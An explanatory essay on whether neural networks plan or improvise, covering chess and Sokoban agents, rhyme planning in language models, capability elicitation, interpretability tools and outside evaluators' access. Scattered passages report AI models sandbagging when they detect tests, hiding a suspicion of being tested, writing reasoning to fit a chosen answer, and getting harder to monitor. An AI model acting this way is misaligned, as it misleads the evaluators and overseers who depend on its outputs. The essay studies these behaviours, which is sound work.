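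*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a later Leela network processes different candidate moves largely in parallel, along separate pathways. A search program, by contrast, uses what it has found in one line to decide which line to examine next. In one position from the paper, the network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8% and gave 28.8% to a queen move that was checkmate, which a program would have found by trying every legal move once.

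Because of how Jenner and colleagues chose their puzzles, their results leave open whether Leela looks ahead only when it succeeds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the tests on 8,648 puzzles in which the network's later layers override a correct solution, and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. These were still difficult tactical puzzles, so nobody yet knows how much Leela looks ahead in quiet positions, where general principles might be enough.

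### What the training label leaves open

Like AlphaZero's network, Leela learned to imitate a search, in this case one carried out by an earlier model, as Jenner and colleagues explain. Its training targets therefore already contained the results of looking ahead with the exact rules of chess, so its training was not model-free. Leela shows that a network can learn to do some of this looking ahead internally, but not that it would have learned to do so from reward alone.

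The Sokoban network is better evidence on that question because it learned only from reward. But its architecture suited the task unusually well. Its memory is laid out like the board, and a push affects only nearby squares, so the network can naturally trace a route through repeated local updates. Guez and colleagues found that a recurrent network without this layout solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any kind of environment.

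The label "model-free" therefore isn't enough to determine what a system computes. The Q-learner at the junction and the Sokoban agent both learned model-free, but only the Sokoban agent forms plans. The evidence for planning is also stronger in the Sokoban agent than in Leela, even though Leela learned from a planner.

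## Can the same text come from planning or from improvising?

The same text can come from either process. Given the same first line of a couplet, one language model chose a rhyme before starting the second line, and another chose one only at the last word. Both couplets rhymed, and researchers could tell the models apart only by examining and changing their activations.

Language models write one token at a time, and their basic training rewards them only for predicting the next token. A model could therefore improvise a rhyming line, writing whatever sounds natural and looking for a rhyme at the end. Or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. Improvising is simpler, but the model may reach the end of the line with no rhyming word that fits.

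### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that it had improvised.

Researchers traced where "rabbit" came from by training a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million *features*. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. Some of the features that contributed most to "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

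This tracing describes the imitation of the model, so the researchers checked it by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, they could make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other token they tried. When they added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the matching word in 70% of cases.

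The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to the words "like a". Without the "rabbit" features, the comparison disappeared too.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may sometimes improvise. They also selected the cases they present from those where the method worked, which they estimate was about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

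Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the carrot example on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced its references to a rabbit, a habit and carrots with a mouse, a house and cheese, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The descriptions also included invented details, such as a white jacket that was not in the prompt, so the intervention is better evidence of a plan than the description alone.

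### The same task without a plan

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model. The version trained to follow instructions wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

They count a model as planning for a later token if one of its features meets two requirements:

- *Future-token encoding*: the later token is among those the feature promotes most strongly.
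- *Precursor influence*: suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the target, and removes the target from the text.

Under one standard, a model is improvising if a feature promotes a word but affects the text only just before that word appears. The case is undecided if the target word was already in the prompt or if the intervention produces nonsense. This standard is weaker than the one Bush and colleagues applied to Sokoban, because it doesn't require the model to compare possible lines.

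In Gemma's couplet, no features met both requirements. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where information about the sound of "grab it" combined with information about compulsion from "had to". Haiku also ended its line with "habit" when researchers suppressed "rabbit", but it had represented "habit" as a candidate since the line break. The two models could therefore reach the same rhyme in different ways.

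The finding that Gemma improvised depends on whether the search found the relevant features. For each token, Nainani and colleagues kept a set of features that reproduced at least 60% of the model's prediction, so they could have missed a plan in the features they left out.

The same model does plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 short Python exercises that it solved. They reached a conclusion on 24, finding that the model planned 13 and improvised 11. One of the planned exercises was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The solution includes "x[1]", where the 1 selects the second element because Python counts from 0. A feature promoting that 1 was already active just before the model wrote an earlier comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, the 1 never appeared, and the program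 failed its test. They found no clear rule for when the model plans or improvises.

### Planning to write "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They define *latent planning* as having an internal representation of a word that causes the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

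The second condition excludes cases in which a model represents a later word but doesn't use it to choose the words before it. A model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation of "Austin" probably did nothing to produce "is".

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple case where both conditions can hold. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model works roughly as follows:

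1. At "is", features for "accountant" become active.
2. These activate features that promote "an".
3. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

All the models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but this is weak evidence of planning because "a" is the more common article. The two smallest models wrote "a" every time. Accuracy on "an" rose steadily with model size, and only the largest of the five exceeded 80%.

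Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features for the planned word. Setting them to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had correctly chosen it before. Multiplying them by five where the models had failed made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a".

There are two simpler explanations. The "accountant" features may promote "an" directly, perhaps because the two words often occur together. But when Hanna and Ameisen changed these features and froze all the others, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, such as those for choosing an article. Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. But Hanna and Ameisen found similar planning features in a second task, where the model has to write "there is 1 dog" and not "there are 1 dog", and this explanation is less plausible there.

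They suggest that models learn planning late because it takes a lot of resources and ordinary training does little to encourage it. If a model predicts "a" where the training text has "an", its next prediction is still based on the correct "an", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own text, a model does have to continue from its mistakes, which may encourage planning more.

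### Longer plans in verse

Planning one word ahead is much easier than planning a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the line. Towards the end, features for "near the end of a line" became active and made the model attend to the first line for the sound it had to match.

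Replacing the features for that sound at the end of the first line with features for a new sound changed the rhyme to match about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each new line and asked the model to fill it in, still steering the model towards the new rhyme. The model found the rhyme no more often than when they gave it the original line, so although the words in between had changed, they didn't seem to lead to the new rhyme any better. Planning several tokens ahead was rare, though in a small minority of couplets the largest models had features that prepared for a short phrase, such as "in the night".

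In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They averaged a model's activations over first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at the end of a new first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B without steering continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

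Changing the rhyme this way doesn't prove that a model plans, because an improviser that looks back at the first line for a rhyme sound would also find the new one. Maar and colleagues therefore tested the words in between. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish the second line. For example, it had to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with nothing to show that the missing word should rhyme with "brick". All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When given steered lines, they supplied the new rhyme at similar rates, although the evidence of planning was weaker in small models.

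The two studies may differ because of their tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the rhyme while it supplied the missing word, so it could find the rhyme even if the earlier words didn't help. Maar and colleagues removed that information about the rhyme, so their test is better at detecting a small contribution from the earlier words. But a small contribution is much less than the model choosing "rabbit" and building a line around it.

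### Information that a model has but doesn't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families store the coming rhyme at the line break, as Haiku does, and whether they use it there.

They first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 percentage points for the smallest model to 38 for the largest. A tester who had only the probe results might have concluded that the largest model in each family plans at the line break.

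Ma and Rui then took pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to be rhymed, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied activations from the second prompt into the model while it continued the first, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results when they replaced the activations in every layer.

| Model | New rhyme after a change at the rhyme word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
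|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break for the rhyme. The other models took it from the rhyme word, even when a probe could also read it at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads.

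These results come from only five pairs of prompts, and Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme. Gemma-3-27B clearly uses a rhyme stored at the line break, but it may store only a sound, and the experiment didn't test whether it writes towards a particular word. The other models showed no effect at the line break, but that doesn't show that they improvise, because they could plan using information that stays at the rhyme word.

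The same caution applies to studies of how far ahead models plan. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models and measured the *mutual information* between a model's activations before it began to answer and its later activations for each token of the answer. Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When the task was to follow an artificial grammar, it had fallen to about a fifth of its initial level ten tokens later. When the task was to find a path through a network of numbered points, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths it was higher for the second intermediate point than for the first, as one might expect if the model works backwards from the goal.

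Each path puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model trained in the usual way solved a short puzzle, its activations had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the correct route it didn't take as with the decoy. On long puzzles the ratio was only 1.45. The model solved 92% of the short puzzles and 60% of the long ones. It may therefore consider both correct routes before choosing one, but it could also represent the second route without using it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

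Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, found that the horizon can change as a model writes. They asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 times in a row. Early in the list, the models' activations predicted little about the number eight tokens later. Near the end, the activations explained nearly 80% of that number's variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. The researchers interpret this as increasing commitment to a plan. But as with the foraging agents, being predictable isn't the same as planning, because the guesses would also become easier to predict if they settled into a pattern.

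### Plans written out in words

Maar and colleagues call a plan *implicit* if it exists only in a model's activations and *explicit* if the model writes it down. A reasoning model could list the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" and note that "rabbit" goes with "carrot" before writing the line. This is planning in the full sense, even if the model improvises every word of the reasoning. Writing out a plan takes test-time compute, but it may let a model like Gemma-2-2B plan a couplet it would otherwise improvise.

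A reader of the reasoning can see which options the model mentioned and what information was available to it when it wrote the answer. They can also edit the written plan and check whether the answer changes, without needing access to the activations.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't show whether the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models towards wrong answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. They interpret this as implicit planning, in which the model chooses the answer first and then writes reasoning to reach it. Reasoning that looks like careful deliberation may therefore have been written to fit an answer already chosen, much as Haiku wrote the second line of its couplet to end on "rabbit".

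A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It gave this explanation after the answer, so the example is weaker evidence about reasoning written before an answer.

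Written reasoning may also leave out things that affect behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of its activations suggested that it did 16% of the time. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, and less than 1% for the real conversations examined. These percentages are uncertain because the descriptions can be wrong.

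### Did planning make a difference?

The difference between planning and improvising showed up in the couplets only under intervention, but in grammar it can show up in ordinary output. Hanna and Ameisen found that models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog". The mid-sized models also had far fewer planning features active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". In these cases, a failure to plan seems to cause a mistake that an ordinary test would catch.

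The programming exercises come closest to a comparison by difficulty. Nainani and colleagues gave the 24 classified exercises to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 exercises that the instruction-trained version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that version had planned. If the six failures had fallen at random among the 24 exercises, the chance of all six being in the planned group would be about 1.3%. The difference is therefore probably real, but the planned exercises may have been harder. The base model also planned in many of them and sometimes chose the wrong target. In one, it planned for both a correct and an incorrect formula, and it reached the right answer when the researchers suppressed the incorrect one.

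None of these studies matched planners with improvisers on easy prompts and then compared them on harder ones. Comparing Haiku with Gemma wouldn't settle the question, because the two models differ in size and training as well as in how they rhyme. A better experiment would use one model that sometimes plans and sometimes improvises:

1. Collect several hundred first lines that the model completes well, and use early interventions to find out which second lines it plans.
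2. Make each task harder, for instance by requiring exactly eight syllables and an animal as the last word, and compare how often the model fails in the two groups.
3. Suppress the features for all the candidate rhymes at the line break, on both the easy and the hard versions. As a control, suppress random features by the same amount.

If planning helps, the model should fail less often on the hard versions of the lines it had planned, and suppressing the plan should hurt performance more on hard prompts than on easy ones. If neither happens, planning probably made little difference to the model's capability on this task. The researchers would have to check for planning again on the hard versions, since a model might improvise easy lines but plan hard ones. They would also have to stop the model from writing out its reasoning, because it could otherwise plan in words even with no plan in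 its activations.

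## Can a system have abilities that its outputs do not show?

A system can compute the right answer and still give a wrong one, so its outputs may not show everything it can do. Leela Chess Zero's network, playing without search, does this in thousands of chess puzzles. A tester who saw only its moves would underestimate it. But the network also looks ahead in these puzzles, so finding that mechanism would not be enough to conclude that it will play the right move.

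### Moves the network finds and then discards

The layers of Leela's network are numbered 0 to 14. After layer 14, a final calculation turns the activations into a probability for each legal move. Sandmann and colleagues used a method called the *logit lens*, which applies this calculation after an earlier layer. To find the move the network would play if it used only the layers up to 9, for example, they set to zero everything that layers 10 to 14 would have added.

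They then held a tournament between these cut-off versions of the network, each playing its most probable move.

| Last layer used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (only the encoded position) | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

In one puzzle, the first readings favoured queen moves, later ones captures, and by layer 9, checks. The winning knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end.

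In other puzzles, the winning move ranks first in an inner layer but is overtaken in a later one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles*, using the filters with which Jenner and colleagues had selected puzzles that seem to require look-ahead. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played, so the network could finish each combination if someone else started it.

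Most of the winning moves look risky because they give up material, as the solution does in 87.3% of the puzzles. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the network plays a quiet move instead. About 2,000 of the puzzles are mates in two.

An inner layer might find a winning move by luck, since some layers favour captures and checks, and more than three quarters of these solutions start with a check. But in 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move is still ranked first after the last step that passes information between squares, so most of these solutions aren't brief accidents in an early layer.

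Look-ahead also seems to contribute to these solutions. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the network's final output gives the winning move a probability of 5.8%. The probability fell to 1.0% when the researchers cut the single connection that carries information back from the player's second move. Among puzzles where look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first at layer 13, cutting the connection displaced that move in only 29.9%. Other connections may carry the same information, or a general preference for checks and captures may explain some of the cases.

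In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's estimate of the game's result is better after the correct move than after the move it chooses.

### Learned caution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers had learned to favor safe moves. They took measures of king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change these measures. The later layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They then worked out which change to the activations would make the network give more weight to the opponent's threats. When they applied the opposite change at layer 13, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

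Some of that improvement probably comes from bolder play in general, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. It gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that it had previously solved. Caution seems to suppress solutions, since the success rate was almost twice as high where an inner layer had already found the answer. Changes in random directions helped much less.

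Rejecting risky moves usually helps, though. The last layer discards many winning moves but raises the network's rating by 598 points, so the full network should score about 97% against a version that stops one layer earlier. Suppose only one in 20 promising sacrifices works. A player who rejects them all will miss the one that wins but be right about the other 19.

Training on the forgotten puzzles would have taught the network to favor the correct moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that the network learns to imitate on these puzzles, and on average the search spent 93.1% of its simulations on the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have made these mistakes by applying a habit from ordinary games where it doesn't fit.

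The causal experiments were run on only one network, although the researchers found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela. They also cite studies of language models in which a correct answer can be read from the middle layers but does not appear in the output. In some of these studies, the prompt contained examples with false answers, and in others the model gave the answer that the user seemed to want.

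### Performance and capability

Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability allows many conditions, and Leela's performance on the forgotten puzzles depends heavily on which ones the tester tries.

A defender of the black-box view can argue that the outputs did show the ability and the tester asked for the wrong one, since two of these conditions need no access to the inner layers. With enough search, the full program solves the forgotten puzzles. A tester could also have the network play the move that leads to the position it rates highest, as in the chess tournament. This should often work, although the 97.0% figure compares only two moves, and the network might rate a third move above both.

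That reply works for Leela, but only if the tester knows that the network produces evaluations as well as moves. Someone playing it on a website that shows only its moves would have no way to see the evaluations.

Evaluators call the attempt to get a system's best possible performance *elicitation*. The usual methods differ in how much access to the system they need.

| Method | What the tester changes | Is the assessment still black-box? |
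|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Instructions, wording or worked examples | Yes |
| More test-time compute | The effort setting or the number of attempts | Yes, if the developer allows it |
| Tools | Access to a calculator, a search engine or a way to run code | Yes, but the result describes the model and its tools together |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training on chosen examples | Partly |
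| Steering | The activations, as in the chess experiment | No |

Fine-tuning is hard to classify. A developer could run the extra training for a tester, who would see only the new model's answers, not its weights. But those answers come from a changed model, and the training may have taught it the ability instead of revealing it.

The amount and content of the training help to show whether it gave the model a new ability or drew out one it already had. Suppose a language model answers 30 out of 100 questions about Roman history correctly. A tester fine-tunes it on 50 worked answers about medieval China, and its score on the Roman questions rises to 80. The 50 answers contained no Roman history, so the model must already have had the necessary information and learned to use it better. If the tester had used 100,000 answers about Rome, the same score would be very little evidence of what the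 original model could do.

Steering raises the same question. Leela solved most of the forgotten puzzles only after researchers altered its activations, and one could argue that the altered network is a different system. That view may be sensible for a customer who will only use the original, but it is less sensible if other people can get the weights and alter the network themselves.

A failure shows only that the methods testers tried didn't work, however much effort they put into elicitation. In an August update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Strictly speaking, the best score a tester obtains is a lower bound, because a better prompt or tool might raise it. Testing at maximum effort makes it less likely that users will later exceed the tested level, but can't rule it out.

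### Two models that pass for something else

A table that holds only the answers to a test would get a perfect score but could do nothing else. A model could also have the ability a test measures and still fail, if it detects the test questions and routes them to a weak component while a much stronger one handles everything else.

Neither design is realistic, but a tester can't rule them out from the score, since each would produce that score. The second is an extreme case of a real concern, that a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test if it can tell it is being tested.

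Adding more questions helps with both models, unless the second one recognises the new questions too. In that case, a tester might have to look inside the model for signs of that recognition.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried something similar with their method of turning activations into written descriptions. They had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents that could read the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. However, the result may not carry over to problems that nobody planted.

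Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than query access. With access to weights and activations, auditors can search more efficiently for inputs that make a model fail, study how it reaches its answers and fine-tune it. With outside-the-box access, they can examine how the developer built the model and choose more relevant tests. The chess experiment used both kinds of access. It required activations to find the forgotten puzzles and Leela's original search settings to rule out the training method as the cause.

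Deeper access carries risks, such as an auditor leaking the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists lower risk of this kind as an advantage of black-box access, and says the need for stronger access should be decided case by case. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, since a report that finds no problems is much weaker evidence if the auditor could only query the system.

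### How far to trust what researchers find inside

Access to a network's internals is useful only if the tools for interpreting them work. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas that seemed to respond to the photographs. The analysis had tested so many points in the brain that some appeared active by chance, and it hadn't corrected for this.

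Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same weakness. Probes and even causal analyses can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating each explanation as an estimate with a margin of error and testing it against specific alternatives.

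Sandmann and colleagues ran some checks of this kind, comparing their steering with random changes and their probes with the same probes on an untrained network. The probes identified the player's second move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on the untrained network were also less accurate on forgotten puzzles, so at least part of that gap probably comes from the puzzles rather than from weaker look-ahead.

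Researchers at the leading companies now expect to explain less about their models. Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to break models into understandable parts and fully describe how those parts work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

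Lindsey sees problems for both sides of this dispute. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey also expects black-box monitoring to become less effective, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

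Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons have an understandable function, even in models with trillions of parameters. In an image network with ordinary design improvements, Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. An older network of the same size, trained on the same data, had an almost unreadable last layer, which is partly why many researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

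Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers will find mechanisms more easily and have less reason to fear that they have imagined them. They would still have to work out which mechanism determines the output when several conflict, and that was the difficulty with Leela. Its look-ahead was real and fairly well understood, but nobody could have predicted the network's move without also knowing about its tendency to play cautiously.

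### What outside evaluators can see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that this is too late and too narrow. Companies use models internally long before the public does, and the risk depends partly on how well a company monitors them. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

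Evaluators gained more access to AI models during 2026. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, on more limited terms.

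The first report under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the argument.

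In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, assessors can talk to the staff responsible and, depending on the task, see source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of a model from different stages of training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

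Transluce and Apollo Research have narrower agreements than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff do not have access comparable to an employee's. They have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, but they can't publish results about internal-only models. Their full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company and has the right to explain publicly what limited its work.

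*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) quotes critics who say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. No assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen over time.

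Most of this access is to the model's training records, its written reasoning and the people who built it. That can reveal a great deal, but it would not have exposed Leela's forgotten puzzles, which were visible only in the activations. Of OpenAI's four assessors, only Goodfire has the stated task of analysing what happens inside the models. It will publish some of what it learns but report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

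## Does knowing the mechanism improve predictions about new situations?

Knowing the mechanism can improve predictions about new situations, but the details help far more than the label "planner" or "model-free". In the revaluation test at the junction, someone who knew the Q-learner's stored values and learning rate could predict exactly when it would switch to the right, while someone who knew only that it was model-free could at best guess that it would adjust slowly.

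Nobody has a complete account of how a large network works, so an assessor who needs to predict its behavior in untested cases has to ask how much a partial account adds to good testing.

### Predicting an agent's next five moves

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly with a learned world model. The DRC network plans without a built-in simulator. IMPALA is an ordinary model-free network that shows no sign of planning.

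They then trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast what each agent would do in unseen levels. It had to name the agent's next five actions and got credit only if all five were right. It also had to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The colour had no effect on the game.

When the predictor saw only the board and MuZero's current action, it got all five of MuZero's next actions right 40% of the time. When it also saw the line of play that MuZero had examined most in its search, it was right 87% of the time. If errors on the five actions were independent, accuracy per action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Seeing Thinker's plans helped about as much.

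Activations from the DRC network and IMPALA helped only moderately with predicting actions and not at all with the blue square, perhaps because the square didn't affect reward and the agents ignored it. Better predictions from activations don't necessarily mean that an agent plans. If IMPALA has no plan to read, its activations must help for some other reason, such as representing the board in a more convenient form.

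Chung and colleagues also ran the DRC and IMPALA agents for five steps inside a learned model of Sokoban and showed the predictor what happened. With an accurate model, this worked even better than reading the explicit planners' plans. Simulation is close to black-box assessment, since the tester needs a model of the environment and a copy of the agent to query, but doesn't need to know how the agent chooses its actions.

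When the world model was poor, action predictions based on the explicit planners' plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulating the other agents. The researchers degraded the model by making it smaller, making a quarter of the agent's actions fail at random, or showing the player up to one square away from its true position. A plan can show what an agent will try even if it is wrong about the result, whereas an agent in a bad simulation faces boards unlike any it has seen and may behave strangely. For predictions about the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

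These comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the agent type, because nobody simulated MuZero or Thinker. The new levels were also the same kind of puzzle as the old ones. The experiment shows that an explicit plan is very informative about the next few moves, but not that planners are easier to predict in an unfamiliar environment.

### Perfect scores and different rules

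Internal evidence should be most useful when systems behave identically on every familiar input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. A network could accept any string with equal numbers of "(" and ")", or it could check that the brackets were properly nested. The string "(())" passes both tests, while "())(" passes only the first. Every string in the training data passed both tests or neither.

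All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings such as "())(", some accepted nearly everything and others rejected nearly everything. The output of a few depended only on the first bracket, although this wasn't true on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues examined the networks' attention heads using only familiar strings. Some heads distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from positions where they hadn't. Networks with at least one such head usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings.

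The heads did not always cause that behaviour. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one kind of nesting head became worse at applying the nesting rule, but networks with another kind became better at it. The presence of the second kind therefore predicted that a network would apply the rule, even though those heads interfered with applying it. Li and colleagues conclude that an internal pattern can help predict behaviour without causing it.

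Discovering that connection required many networks whose behaviour on the new strings could be checked, and an assessor with one large model doesn't have them. Anyone who thought of testing "())(" could also have learned the network's rule from a few queries.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) compare internal and external evidence more directly. They tried to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after they changed the form of its questions. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, though the change shouldn't affect the answer.

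Their method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses activations that earlier research had linked to a step in the task, such as comparing the price with a limit. The researchers copy those activations from the new question into the model while it works on questions it is known to answer correctly. If the model then gives the same answer it gave to the new question, it probably carried out the step in its usual way on the new question, and that answer is probably right.

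They compared this with the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens. Their score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. With the lira sign, confidence scored at most 0.63 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.86. The internal method was the best of those tested on 8 of 10 changes to the questions. It scored lower than confidence on longer prompts in an instruction-following task, 0.86 to 0.93.

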